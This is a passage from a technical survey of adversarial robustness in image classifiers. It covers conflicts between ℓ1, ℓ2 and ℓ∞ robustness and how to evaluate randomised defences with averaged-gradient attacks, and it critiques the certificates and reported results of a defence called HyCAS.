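ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness nevertheless conflict on this data. The ℓ2 ball of radius 2 contains the ℓ1 ball of radius 2, so an ℓ2 attacker can also reverse x₀, and the 50% bound still holds. With α = 4, p₀ = 0.95 and d = 3,072, the ℓ∞ radius is 0.144. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has 95% accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack, and one that uses only the weak features has about 98% under any ℓ2 attack of radius 2, but no single classifier can average more than 50% over the two. The ℓ2 radius here is about 14 times the ℓ∞ radius, close to the ratio of 16 between the usual CIFAR-10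 radii.

This proves that a conflict between ℓ2 and ℓ∞ robustness is possible, but real images may not have this structure. Tramèr and Boneh describe their distribution as much simpler than real data. The WideResNet-70-16 fine-tuned with RAMP has 54.7% accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and 74.6% against ℓ2 attacks. The average is well over 50%, on a ten-class problem where guessing gives 10%.

Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on CIFAR-10 found a moderate conflict between ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness. A network trained only against ℓ∞ attacks of radius 4/255 reached 71.0% accuracy under those attacks, and one trained only against ℓ1 attacks of radius 2000/255 reached 66.2% under those. A single network could therefore at best have reached 66.2% when the attacker could use either. Training with MAX reached 61.1%, and with AVG 59.4%. Both of these networks classified all the attacked training images correctly,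 so the shortfall was in generalising to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they failed to learn features robust to both attacks.

### Croce and Hein's ℓ2 guarantee from ℓ1 and ℓ∞

Although ℓ1 and ℓ∞ robustness can be hard to achieve together, a classifier that has both also has some ℓ2 robustness. Croce and Hein prove a weaker and a stronger version of this. The weaker one holds for any classifier with certified radii ε₁ in ℓ1 and ε∞ in ℓ∞. An adversarial example must be outside both balls, and the shortest such perturbation has ℓ2 length

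√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)² / (d − 1))

The smallest perturbation in ℓ2 norm that lies outside both the certified ℓ1 and ℓ∞ balls has one entry of size ε∞ and spreads the rest of its ℓ1 length evenly over the others. For ℓ1 radius 12 and ℓ∞ radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, this gives a certified ℓ2 radius of 0.218. The ℓ1 certificate alone gives 12/√d = 0.217, where d = 3072 is the number of input values, so adding the ℓ∞ certificate barely increases the ℓ2 radius.

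The stronger version applies where the classifier is linear, so that its boundary also misses every point between the two balls. Together with the balls, those points form the convex hull, and the largest ℓ2 ball inside it has a radius of approximately

√(ε₁ · ε∞)

The formula is exact when ε₁/ε∞ is a whole number. It does not contain d, so the guarantee does not weaken at higher resolution. In the same example, it gives 0.61, almost three times as much. A linear classifier would need an ℓ1 radius of about 8 to guarantee the usual ℓ2 radius of 0.5 alongside an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

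A ReLU network gets the stronger guarantee only if both balls fit inside the linear region around the image. Certificates from an ordinary verifier do not show that the network is linear there, so alone they give only the weaker guarantee.

Trained networks seem to behave roughly as the linear case predicts. Tramèr and Boneh built an attack that mixes ℓ1 and ℓ∞ perturbations, so it can reach any point in the convex hull. It reduced the accuracy of their MAX network only from 61.1% to 58.0%. E-AT, which trains on ℓ1 and ℓ∞ examples but never on ℓ2 ones, gives similar evidence. At the usual radii, its ResNet-18 still has 67.5% accuracy against ℓ2 attacks of radius 0.5, higher than MAX. When Jiang and Singh raised the ℓ2 radius to 1.5, far beyond the predicted 0.61, E-AT fell to 25.5%, while MAX, which trains on ℓ2 examples, kept 35.7%.

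Croce and Hein trained networks with a penalty called MMR-Universal to turn the stronger result into certificates. The penalty pushes the region edges and decision boundaries away from each training image in ℓ1 and ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10, with radii of 2 in ℓ1, 0.1 in ℓ2 and 2/255 in ℓ∞, their network had 53.0% clean accuracy, 35.4% certified union accuracy and 36.2% union accuracy under attack. A network of the same kind, adversarially trained on all three norms, had higher clean accuracy (64.6%) and higher union accuracy under attack (42.9%), but the verifiers could not certify any test image in all three norms.

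## Testing a defence that uses randomness

PGD and AutoAttack work best on a network that computes the same function every time it runs. Some defences draw new random numbers inside the network for each image, so an attacker follows the gradient of a function the network may never compute again. These defences have some of the highest reported ℓ∞ accuracies for small networks. Many of those figures come from attacks on a single random draw, and for at least one defence the whole gain disappeared when the attack averaged over many draws.

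### Four defences with noise inside the network

Parametric noise injection (PNI), from Rakin, He and Fan (2018), in *Parametric Noise Injection*, adds Gaussian noise to the weights of every layer. Each weight w becomes

w + α · η, with η drawn from N(0, s²)

where s is the standard deviation of the layer's own weights and α is a scale that the network learns, one per layer. Ordinary training drives α almost to zero, because noise raises the training loss. With adversarial training, the first five convolutions of a ResNet-20 kept values between 0.05 and 0.77, but every later layer fell below 0.04.

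In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) argue that this shrinking noise limits PNI. Their method adds Gaussian noise to the output of each convolution and learns a separate noise scale for every entry. A term in the training loss encourages larger scales, and a fixed minimum keeps every scale above zero.

*Adversarial Robustness via Random Projection Filters* (Dong and Xu, 2023) replaces three quarters of the filters in the first layer with random projection filters (RPF), whose weights are Gaussian random numbers drawn again on every run. Training adjusts only the other parameters. Replacing all the first-layer filters lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 73.6%.

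Random weight sampling (CTRW) multiplies the features entering one early layer by random weights. In *Adversarial Robustness through Random Weight Sampling*, Ma, Dong and Xu train the means and standard deviations of these weights, but keep the standard deviations above a lower bound.

All four methods need noise during both training and testing. In *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020), a network trained without noise did no better than random guessing when noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 was added at test time.

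The table gives the authors' own CIFAR-10 results at ℓ∞ 8/255. The last column is the same network with adversarial training and no noise.

| Defence | Network | Attack | Accuracy (%) | Without noise (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PNI | ResNet-20 | PGD, 7 steps | 45.9 | 39.1 |
| Learn2Perturb | ResNet-18 | PGD, 7 steps | 56.1 | 43.9 |
| RPF | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 61.3 | 52.2 |
| RPF | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 64.4 | 47.7 |
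| CTRW | ResNet-18 | PGD, 20 steps | 69.5 | 52.2 |
| CTRW | ResNet-18 | AutoAttack | 73.6 | 47.7 |

### Why internal noise gives no certificate

The smoothing proof requires noise on the image itself. If the noise is added at a later layer, the layers before it can enlarge the perturbation. When Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ follows layers with a proven Lipschitz constant L, a vote over the outputs has a certified ℓ2 radius of σΦ⁻¹(p)/L, where p is the winning class's share of the vote. Learn2Perturb and CTRW put no limit on L.

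In RPF, a quarter of the first-layer filters pass on the image without any noise, and the later layers could rely on those filters alone. The network would then return the same label on every draw, whether or not there was an adversarial example nearby, so even a unanimous vote doesn't prove that there is none.

In PNI and CTRW, the noise multiplies the input to a layer, so the noise is zero wherever that input is zero. A perturbation therefore changes the noise as well as the signal, which the smoothing proof does not cover. Smoothing any of these networks would still give a certificate, but the certificate would come from the noise added to the image.

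### Robust accuracy when the answer varies

For a randomised classifier, "correct under attack" can mean three things. Let q(δ) be the share of random draws on which the network labels the perturbed image x + δ correctly.

- **Single draw.** The system runs the network once. The image contributes the lowest value of q(δ) over the allowed set, which can be any number between 0 and 1.
- **Average over draws.** The system averages the logits over many draws and returns the class with the highest average. The image counts as robust if this class is correct for every allowed δ.
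- **Majority vote.** The system returns the most frequent label. The image counts as robust if the correct label wins for every allowed δ.

*On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) uses the first definition. The attacker chooses the perturbation most likely to cause an error, and must do so before the system makes its random draw.

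A single random draw, a majority vote over many draws, and a classifier that averages the outputs over draws can disagree on the same input. Suppose there are two classes, and the correct one leads by 1 on 60% of draws and trails by 2 on the other 40%. A single draw is right 60% of the time, and a vote over many draws is almost always right. The average margin is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2 = −0.2, so the averaged classifier is wrong.

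Single-draw accuracy also assumes that the attacker has only one try. If an input fools 10% of independent draws, the probability of at least one success in 20 tries is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

An attacker who can keep resubmitting a picture to an upload filter will probably get it through, even though the randomised classifier is right about that picture on 90% of draws. A majority vote over 101 draws would almost never misclassify that picture. But if the classifier gets an input wrong on 60% of draws, the same vote gets it wrong about 98% of the time.

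An overall accuracy of 60% doesn't show how much an attacker gains from repeated queries. The attacker gains nothing if the network is right on every draw for 60% of the images and wrong on every draw for the rest. But if it is right on 60% of draws for every image, 20 tries would defeat it on almost all of them. A tester can distinguish these cases only by reporting q(δ) for each image.

A defence can avoid the difficulty by not drawing new random values at test time. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) draws several sets of random projection filters before training, trains one network with each set, and takes a majority vote. The filters stay fixed afterwards, so the result is a deterministic ensemble. *Effective and Robust Multimodal Medical Image Analysis* (2026) also describes its random projection filters as fixed, yet credits them with making white-box attacks harder. If the filters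 keep the same values at test time, an attacker with access to the network can read them like any other weights.

### Attacking one draw and scoring another

Ma and colleagues test CTRW by drawing one set of random weights, running the entire attack against it, and then drawing a new set to score the result. Dong and Xu likewise redraw their filters between the attack and the scoring. Scoring on a new draw is right because the attacker cannot predict it, but the test is weakened by running the attack against a single draw, which measures how well an adversarial example transfers from one network to another. Ma and colleagues describe the procedure as turning a white-box attack into a black-box one. However, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise, so they can sample it many times and look for a perturbation that works on most draws.

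A simple model shows how much averaging gradients over random draws can strengthen an attack. The loss is locally linear, and its gradient on each draw of the defence's randomness is the sum of a shared part of length 1 and a random part of length 3. In high dimensions, the random parts of different draws are almost perpendicular to each other and to the shared part. An ℓ2 step of length 1 along one draw's gradient raises the loss by 3.16 on that draw but by only 0.32 on a new one. Averaging the gradient over k draws shrinks the random part by a factor of √k. A step of the same length along the averaged gradient raises the loss on a new draw by 0.73 for k = 10, 0.86 for k = 25 and 0.96 for k = 100, and the increase approaches 1 as k grows. An attack on one draw would therefore have about a third of the effect of the best attack, and the defence would look much stronger than it is.

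One of Dong and Xu's results fits this explanation well. DeepFool, an attack that stops just past the decision boundary, reduced the accuracy of their noise-free network to 0.35%, while accuracy with RPF was 79.4% under the same attack. A perturbation that barely crosses the boundary for one set of filters will often fall short of it for the next set.

CTRW is designed to make attacks transfer poorly between random draws. Ma and colleagues derive their lower bound on the noise by requiring gradients from different draws to point in dissimilar directions. Accuracy under PGD was 69.5% with the bound and 54.6% without it, when the noise shrank towards zero. Some of that 15-point difference may be real robustness, but an attack on a single draw cannot measure how much.

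### The test, step by step

1. **State what the system returns.** It may use a single draw, an average or a vote. The attacker should have the weights and the noise distribution, but not the draw used for scoring.
2. **Measure a noise-free baseline.** Train the same network in the same way without noise and attack it. Then attack the randomised network with its noise switched off.
3. **Average the gradients.** This is expectation over transformation (EOT). At every step of PGD, replace the gradient of one draw with

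   g = (1/k) · Σ ∇ₓ L(f(x + δ, zᵢ), y)

   where z₁ to z_k are independent draws of the noise. If the system averages its logits, average them first and then take the gradient of the loss.
4. **Raise k until accuracy stops falling.** Doubling it each time is enough. Then increase the number of steps and restarts in the same way.
5. **Run AutoAttack's version for randomised models.** It uses two untargeted forms of APGD and averages each gradient over 20 draws by default. If step 4 showed that 20 draws are too few, raise this number too.
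6. **Add attacks that do not use the network's gradients.** Square Attack can use scores averaged over many draws. Adversarial examples made on the networks from step 2 test transfer.
7. **Score each final perturbation on at least 100 new draws.** Report the average accuracy, the accuracy of the vote and how q(δ) varies between images.

The draws in step 7 must be new because an attack can succeed by luck. AutoAttack normally counts an attack as successful as soon as any attempt produces a wrong label. Suppose a perturbation fools the classifier on 10% of draws. If the attack checks it 20 times, it will usually record a success, although the classifier would be right on 90% of new draws. The tester should therefore choose the best perturbation on one set of draws and score it on another. Otherwise the test can understate single-draw accuracy.

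With 25 draws per step, 10 steps and 5 restarts, an attack needs 1,250 gradient computations per image. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity describe a faster attack that might help. It starts APGD with the cross-entropy loss and then switches to the loss based on ratios of logit differences. On one CIFAR-10 network, it lowered accuracy to 67.4% in 275 seconds, while targeted APGD took 1,938 seconds to reach 67.3%. They tested it only on deterministic networks. They also describe APGD as averaging gradients over several random passes before its main loop, so a tester should check that the implementation keeps averaging at every later step.

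### Warning signs

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described five signs in 2018 that a defence hides its gradients instead of removing adversarial examples:

- One-step attacks do better than attacks with many steps.
- Black-box attacks do better than white-box attacks.
- Attacks with no limit on size still fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger radius does not make the attack more successful.

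The published results for RPF and CTRW show the first sign and a related one, which is higher accuracy under AutoAttack than under plain PGD. AutoAttack includes a stronger form of PGD, so accuracy under it should be no higher. The table gives accuracy for the three ResNet-18 networks.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | FGSM, 1 step | MIFGSM, 5 steps | PGD, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | 56.7 | 55.0 | 52.2 | 47.7 |
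| RPF | 62.7 | 60.7 | 61.3 | 64.4 |
| CTRW | 66.5 | 65.5 | 69.5 | 73.6 |

Without noise, each stronger attack lowers accuracy further. With CTRW, the one-step attack lowers accuracy more than 20-step PGD does, and AutoAttack lowers it least. With RPF, five steps of MIFGSM (an attack that adds momentum to the gradient) lower accuracy slightly more than 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack again lowers it least. A likely reason is that a longer attack fits its perturbation more closely to the random draws it has used, which helps little against a new draw.

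The figures to quote are the lowest in each row, 60.7% for RPF and 65.5% for CTRW. On ImageNet, CTRW's accuracy rose from 59.3% under 10 steps of PGD to 60.2% under 50, which is another reason to doubt the attack.

A defence can hide its gradients without showing any of the five signs. Rakin and colleagues reported that PNI showed none of them. They also ran PGD for up to 100 steps and found that accuracy stopped falling after about 40 steps and stayed above that of the noise-free network. They concluded that random gradients were not the main cause of PNI's robustness. But extra steps don't replace averaging the gradient over many noise samples, since each step may still follow a gradient that is mostly noise.

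Their own results gave another reason for caution. When they switched off the noise in the trained ResNet-20, its accuracy under PGD fell from 45.9% to 31.5%, well below the 39.1% of ordinary adversarial training. The whole gain therefore depended on noise being present during the test. This is a reason to check whether the noise hides the gradients, but it does not prove that it does, because noise could also help by correcting errors.

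### How the defences fared under averaged gradients

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) re-tested PNI with EOT. They trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and fine-tuned DeiT-S, a small transformer, on all 1,000. Every attack used 10 steps and 5 restarts. They averaged gradients over 25 draws for the ResNet and 5 for the transformer. The figures below are for PNI with one noise scale per layer.

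| Accuracy (%) | No noise, PGD | PNI, PGD | PNI, PGD with EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 2/255 | 65.4 | 70.3 | 62.7 |
| ResNet-50, 4/255 | 50.9 | 60.6 | 44.5 |
| DeiT-S, 2/255 | 42.3 | 44.8 | 40.6 |
| DeiT-S, 4/255 | 27.2 | 31.1 | 25.9 |

PNI appeared to raise the ResNet's accuracy under attack at 4/255 by almost ten points. When the attack used averaged gradients, the ResNet with PNI scored more than six points lower than the one without noise. Popovic and colleagues tried other ways of placing and scaling the noise, and all 16 randomised networks scored below their noise-free baselines.

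Two things may make PNI look worse here than it is. The randomised networks were more accurate on clean images (82.0% against 78.1% for the ResNet at 4/255), so PNI may have traded some robustness for clean accuracy. Popovic and colleagues also do not explain how they scored the five restarts. If one wrong answer in any restart counted as a successful attack, a randomised network could fail by bad luck in any of the five. Neither point explains the fall from 60.6% to 44.5%, because both figures come from the same network with the same number of restarts.

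Jeddi and colleagues ran their own EOT test on CIFAR-10, averaging over 80 draws, and found much smaller drops. The table is based on the assumption that they used the same ResNet-18 networks as in their main comparison. Adv-BNN is an adversarially trained network that draws its weights from a learned distribution.

| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 (%) | PGD, 7 steps | With EOT |
|---|---|---|
| PNI | 49.4 | 48.7 |
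| Adv-BNN | 53.6 | 51.2 |
| Learn2Perturb | 56.1 | 53.3 |

PNI lost less than one point in this test and 16 in the other. The datasets, networks, radii and attack strengths all differ, so the two results do not strictly contradict each other. Still, Jeddi and colleagues tested their own defence and do not report trying more than 80 draws or seven steps.

Learn2Perturb's lead also depends on the baseline. Jeddi and colleagues compare it with a noise-free network that has 43.9% accuracy under PGD, but the noise-free ResNet-18 in Dong and Xu's paper has 52.2% under a longer attack. Learn2Perturb's accuracy is about one point higher than that. Some of the other comparisons also look unreliable, because Jeddi and colleagues list exactly 54.62 ± 0.06 for both Adv-BNN and Learn2Perturb at three different network depths, which is probably a copying error.

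The main papers for RPF and CTRW give no results with averaged gradients. Both defences improve on the noise-free network by more than PNI does, but until someone attacks them with EOT and enough draws, it is unclear whether those gains come mostly from robustness or from attacks failing to transfer between random draws.

### The theoretical case for randomness

Pinot and colleagues prove that some randomised classifiers can lose only a limited amount of accuracy under attack. Their condition is a local form of Lipschitz continuity. For any two images within distance r of each other, the distributions of the labels must differ by at most ε in total variation, which is the largest difference in the probability of any event. It follows that

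accuracy under attack ≥ clean accuracy − ε

for a single draw and any perturbation of size up to r. The proof is short. "The label is wrong" is an event, so a perturbation can raise its probability by at most ε on each image, and averaging over images gives the result.

Gaussian noise on the image satisfies the condition in ℓ2, with

ε = 2Φ(r / 2σ) − 1

for any network that follows, because later computation cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. At σ = 0.5 and r = 0.3, ε is 0.24, so a network that labels an image correctly on 90% of draws still does so on at least 66% after the attack. This is weaker than the 75% from the smoothing proof, which also uses the starting share.

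On CIFAR-10, Pinot and colleagues report clean accuracy above 82% and guaranteed accuracy of 45% at ℓ2 radius 0.5. Their paper defines pixel values between −1 and 1. If the experiments use that scale, the radius is 0.25 on the usual 0-to-1 scale.

The bound gives almost no guarantee at the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Covering all perturbations of that size requires an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, at which accuracy could fall by 92 points with σ = 0.5. Limiting the loss to 20 points would require σ = 3.4, more than three times the difference between a black pixel and a white one. Noise inside the network meets the theorem's condition only if the defender can also bound how much the earlier layers amplify a change to the input, so the theorem does not support the ℓ∞ results reported for PNI, Learn2Perturb, RPF or CTRW.

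Pinot and colleagues also bound the gap between training and test error by ε plus a term of order √(NK/n). K is the number of classes, n is the number of training images, and N is the number of balls of radius r needed to cover the possible inputs. N can be extremely large for photographs, and Pinot and colleagues acknowledge that the result relies on a strong assumption about the data.

Dong and Xu cite earlier work by Pinot and others for the claim that a random mixture of classifiers can be more robust than any single one. The simplest case has two classifiers that an attacker can fool on the same image, but only with different perturbations. Each classifier alone has a robust accuracy of zero on that image. If the system picks one at random after the attacker has committed to a perturbation, it classifies the image correctly at least half the time.

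This shows that a mixture can beat its own members. Whether it can beat every deterministic classifier depends on the number of classes, and with two classes it cannot. Suppose a randomised classifier gives the first label with probability p(x). For each threshold t between 0 and 1, there is a deterministic classifier that gives the first label exactly when p(x) exceeds t. The randomised classifier's error under attack equals the average of these classifiers' errors under attack over all t, so at least one of them does at least as well.

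With three classes, a randomised classifier can be more robust than any deterministic one. An example is three equally likely images with different labels, placed so that the ℓ2 balls around each pair overlap but no point lies in all three. This happens when each pair is 1.73 to 2 times the radius apart. In each overlap, a deterministic classifier must choose one label, so it can be robust on at most one of the three images (33%). A randomised classifier can choose between the two possible labels with equal probability, which makes it right at least half the time on every image.

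The three-image example is impossible in ℓ∞, because ℓ∞ cubes that overlap in pairs always share a common point. Five images in a ring still work if each image's cube overlaps only the cubes of its two neighbours, and neighbouring images have different labels. The best deterministic classifier is then robust on two of the five images, or 40%, and the randomised one again reaches 50%. In both examples, the randomised classifier has an advantage only if the attacker gets a single try. With two tries at an input in one of the overlaps, the attacker succeeds 75% of the time.

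## Checking a defence said to achieve both: HyCAS

Dhar and colleagues presented HyCAS at the ICLR conference in 2026 as a defence that improves both certified ℓ2 accuracy and empirical ℓ∞ accuracy. It combines a Lipschitz constraint, Gaussian noise on the image and random numbers inside the network. Their published proof does not establish the Lipschitz constant that the margin certificate needs, and they ran the attacks against a single draw of the network's noise. Some of the certified results could still be correct, because ordinary smoothing can certify the same network without a Lipschitz constant.

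### How a HyCAS block works

HyCAS replaces every convolution in an ordinary ResNet with a block that sends its input through three parallel streams:

- **SNCAN** applies a spectrally normalised convolution.
- **RPFAN** mixes the channels with an orthogonal matrix and then applies random Gaussian filters, which it rescales to keep their norm at or below 1. The filters come from RPF.
- **FDPAN** splits the input into coarse and fine wave patterns with a discrete cosine transform and removes the finest ones. It then mixes the channels and applies a spectrally normalised convolution.

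Each stream also contains a random mask, which multiplies each entry by its own number between 0 and 1 and adds the product to the original value. For example, an entry of 0.8 with a mask value of 0.25 becomes 1.0. FDPAN uses two masks.

For each channel, a gate then takes a weighted average of the three streams' outputs, using learned weights that are the same for every image. The block applies one more random mask to the result.

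A convolution with constant 1 followed by a mask can at most double the distance between two inputs, so Dhar and colleagues give each stream a Lipschitz constant of 2. They argue that the gate does not increase this constant and that a network of such blocks also has a constant of 2. They average the logits over the internal noise and certify an ℓ2 radius of margin/4, using the formula margin/(2L) with L = 2. An image therefore needs a margin of 3 to be certified at radius 0.75. They call the certificate tight, but a constant of 2 for the whole logit vector would justify a radius of margin/(2√2), which is 41% larger.

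HyCAS also has an ordinary smoothing certificate, which does not depend on the constant of 2. For every vote, the certifier draws new internal noise as well as new noise on the image.

### The reported certified accuracy

The table gives the certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 that Dhar and colleagues report. "Smoothing" is the original method of Cohen and colleagues, and ARS is a later version that adapts the noise to the image.

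| CIFAR-10 | σ | Clean | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing | 0.25 | 75.3 | 43.4 | 26.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Smoothing | 0.5 | 65.2 | 41.3 | 32.4 | 23.2 | 9.3 | 0 |
| ARS | 0.25 | 84.1 | 51.4 | 39.1 | 30.9 | 16.2 | 0 |
| ARS | 0.5 | 78.4 | 50.2 | 38.9 | 31.8 | 19.7 | 8.5 |
| HyCAS | 0.25 | 85.4 | 56.7 | 44.3 | 36.5 | 22.9 | 8.5 |
| HyCAS | 0.5 | 80.7 | 54.8 | 44.3 | 36.8 | 23.4 | 12.5 |

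HyCAS leads the methods it is compared with at every radius, but the comparison leaves out some strong ones. Salman and colleagues certified 58% at radius 0.5 in 2019, slightly more than HyCAS. They also certified 24% at radius 1.75. HyCAS certifies 23.4% at radius 1.5, so it can certify no more than that at 1.75.

On ImageNet, HyCAS certifies up to 55.6% of images at radius 0.5 and 41.1% at radius 1.0, compared with 52.7% and 39.1% for ARS. Dhar and colleagues certified 500 images, so each figure has a standard error of about two points, and the lead over ARS at radius 1.0 is no larger than that. Denoised smoothing reached 64.4% and 52.4% in tests by Sun and colleagues, but with several times as many parameters.

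Some of the ImageNet baselines look wrong. The table lists 48.7% at radius 0.25 and nothing at 0.5 for ordinary smoothing with σ = 0.25, but Cohen and colleagues certified 49% at 0.5. Their 37% at radius 1.0 also seems to appear as 36.8% at 0.5. Someone probably copied the results for radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 into the columns for 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. If so, HyCAS would lead ordinary smoothing at radius 1.0 by about four points instead of the 41 in the table.

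The Lipschitz baselines have the opposite problem. Dhar and colleagues report that SLL reaches 70.2% clean accuracy on ImageNet and up to 39.1% certified accuracy at radius 1.0. The best LipNeXt network, with far more parameters, reached only 22.4% at that radius. If the SLL figure came from a Lipschitz certificate, a method from 2023 would have beaten every later Lipschitz network by a wide margin. Dhar and colleagues may have smoothed SLL, but they do not say so.

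At radius 1.0, HyCAS also certifies more images than ARS on CelebA, a set of face photographs (36.9% against 31.6%), and on NIH-CXR, a set of chest X-rays (41.4% against 34.1%). The NIH-CXR difference is the 7.3-point gain reported in the abstract. The CelebA result comes from 200 images and has a standard error of more than three points.

### Whether the constant of 2 holds

The following objections are based on calculations from the published formulas, not on a peer review or another paper, so anyone relying on them should repeat the calculations.

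Lipschitz bounds multiply across layers, so ten HyCAS blocks that each have a Lipschitz constant of 2 have a combined bound of 1,024. The main text nevertheless claims that any stack of blocks has a constant of 2. In the appendix's remedy, the program multiplies the bounds of all the blocks after training to get a total L, then scales the final layer by 2/L. This caps the network's constant at 2, provided L is a true upper bound.

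However, the scaling shrinks the margin by the same factor. With ten blocks, it divides the final layer's output by 512. A certificate at radius 0.75 needs a margin of 3 after scaling, which means a margin of 1,536 before scaling. If each of ResNet-110's 109 convolutions becomes a block with a bound of 2, the same certificate would need a margin of about 10³³ before scaling.

The blocks may stretch distances much less than this in practice. According to the appendix, each mask is a product of eight numbers between 0 and 1. If all eight were 0.5, the mask would be 0.004 and would barely change the signal. If each block had a proven constant of 1.01, the constant for all 109 blocks together would be about 3, and the network would need a margin of only 4.4 before scaling. But each of the eight numbers can reach 1, so proving such a bound would require a stricter limit on the masks.

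**The gate can increase distances.** Suppose one stream turns a number x into the two channels (x, 0), and another turns it into (0, x). Each stream has Lipschitz constant 1. A gate that takes the first channel from the first stream and the second channel from the second stream returns (x, x), which has constant √2. The gate's weights are never exactly 0 or 1, but training can bring them arbitrarily close.

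The proof bounds the change in each channel separately and takes the largest, but the ℓ2 norm adds the squares of the changes in all channels. With three streams, the gate can increase the constant by a factor of up to √3. A single weight per stream, shared by all channels, would avoid the problem, because a weighted average of the streams' whole outputs cannot change more than the output that changes most.

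**The bound leaves out the last mask.** The formula for a block applies a mask after the gate, which can double distances again, but the proof covers only the steps up to the gate. If each stream has a constant of 2, the block's bound becomes 2 × √3 × 2, or about 6.9. To certify radius 0.75, a network of ten blocks would then need a margin of about 380 million before scaling. If the program uses 2 for each block instead of 6.9, the scaling is too weak and the claimed radii are unproven.

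**FDPAN has two masks.** Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a simple bound of 4 on how much the stream can stretch distances, and they say that scaling the skip connection reduces the bound to 2. They mention a weight of at most 1/3 in their theorem. If that weight multiplied what each mask adds, two masks would stretch distances by at most (4/3)², or about 1.8, so scaling could bring the bound below 2. But the weight does not appear in the formula for the stream or in the training algorithm, and the proof for FDPAN covers only one mask.

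**The masks appear to depend on the image.** The proof assumes that a mask's values are random and drawn independently of the features it multiplies. The method described in the appendix instead computes two attention maps from those features, adds noise to them and uses the result as the mask. Perturbing the image then changes both the features and the mask.

This can break the bound. Suppose one feature has the value 10, and its mask is 1/(1 + e^(−4t)), where t is another feature close to 0. Raising t by 0.01 raises the mask by about 0.01 and the masked value by about 0.1. The output changes about ten times as much as the input, and a larger feature would make this factor larger. The appendix also describes the noise as independent of the data, so the code may differ from the formulas.

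HyCAS estimates the norm of each new set of random filters with two rounds of power iteration, which approaches the true norm from below. It then averages the estimates over the batch instead of taking the largest, which lowers the value further. The rescaled filters can therefore have a Lipschitz constant above 1.

None of this shows that a trained HyCAS network has a constant above 2, but that would be easy to test. The tester fixes one draw of the internal noise and runs two nearby images through the network. If the distance between their logits is more than twice the distance between the images, the claimed constant is false. The tester can use gradient ascent to search for such pairs. Dhar and colleagues have released their code, so others can also check how it computes the masks and the final scaling.

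### Two certificates for different classifiers

The published description uses the name HyCAS for four ways of producing a label.

| Version | Noise on the image | Noise inside the network | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote | Yes | New on every run | Smoothing certificate |
| Averaged logits | No | Averaged over many runs | Margin certificate in the text |
| Frozen network | No | One fixed draw | Margin certificate in the algorithm |
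| Single run | No | One new draw per image | Attack tests |

The vote and the frozen network can give different labels for the same image. The certification algorithm nevertheless computes the smoothing radius for the vote and the margin radius for the frozen network, then returns the larger radius with its label. The result may be wrong even if both certificates are correct.

Suppose the vote returns "cat" with radius 0.6, and the frozen network returns "dog" with radius 0.5. The algorithm returns "cat" and claims that the label is safe within 0.6. An attacker then moves the image by 0.1. Both classifiers keep their labels, but the vote's radius can fall to 0.5 and the frozen network's can rise to 0.57. The algorithm would then return "dog", so its label can change at a sixth of the claimed radius.

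The problem can also occur when the two classifiers agree at the original image. If both return "cat", with radii of 0.6 and 0.1, the second may switch to "dog" just beyond a distance of 0.1 and become more confident farther out. By a distance of about 0.41, its radius can exceed the first classifier's, and the algorithm then returns "dog".

A defender can avoid this by choosing one classifier before seeing the image. Dhar and colleagues say in the text that they report two radii, one for each classifier, which would be sound. But their tables give a single certified accuracy for each radius, so it is unclear whether the figures come from the vote, the margin or the larger of the two.

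With 100,000 samples, the sampling ceiling is a radius of 0.95 for σ = 0.25 and 1.9 for σ = 0.5. HyCAS with σ = 0.25 has non-zero results at 1.0, 1.25, 1.5 and 2.0 on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. If the stated settings are correct, these results and those at 2.0 with σ = 0.5 can only come from the margin certificate, so they depend entirely on the constant of 2.

On ImageNet, HyCAS has a claimed certified accuracy of 40.7% at radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25, and a clean accuracy of 72.3%. If this is correct, HyCAS has nearly twice the certified accuracy of the best LipNeXt network with about a twentieth as many parameters.

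The 44.3% at radius 0.75 on CIFAR-10 is below the ceiling for both noise levels, so a vote could certify it. Results from the vote alone would show whether it does.

Some baselines also exceed the ceiling. Dhar and colleagues say ARS has the same radius bound as smoothing, yet they list 16.2% for ARS at radius 1.5 with σ = 0.25. Certifying that radius at that noise level would take about seven billion samples per image. At radius 1.0 with σ = 0.25, they list impossible results even for ordinary smoothing: 10.5% on HAM10000, a set of skin-lesion photographs, and 15.7% on NIH-CXR. So many impossible entries make the size of HyCAS's lead over smoothing methods uncertain too.

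The margin certificate for averaged logits has a smaller gap. It requires a lower confidence bound on the top average logit and an upper confidence bound on the runner-up, but the appendix does not give a formula for either. The exact interval used for votes does not apply, because a logit can be any real number. A suitable bound would need a proven limit on the size of the logits and would have to cover every class that might be the runner-up.

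If the constant of 2 did hold for every draw of the internal noise, HyCAS could offer a guarantee for a single run, without any vote, which smoothing cannot. A defender could measure the share of draws on which the correct class leads by more than 4r. A single run would then be correct with at least that probability after any perturbation up to length r.

### Accuracy under ℓ∞ attack

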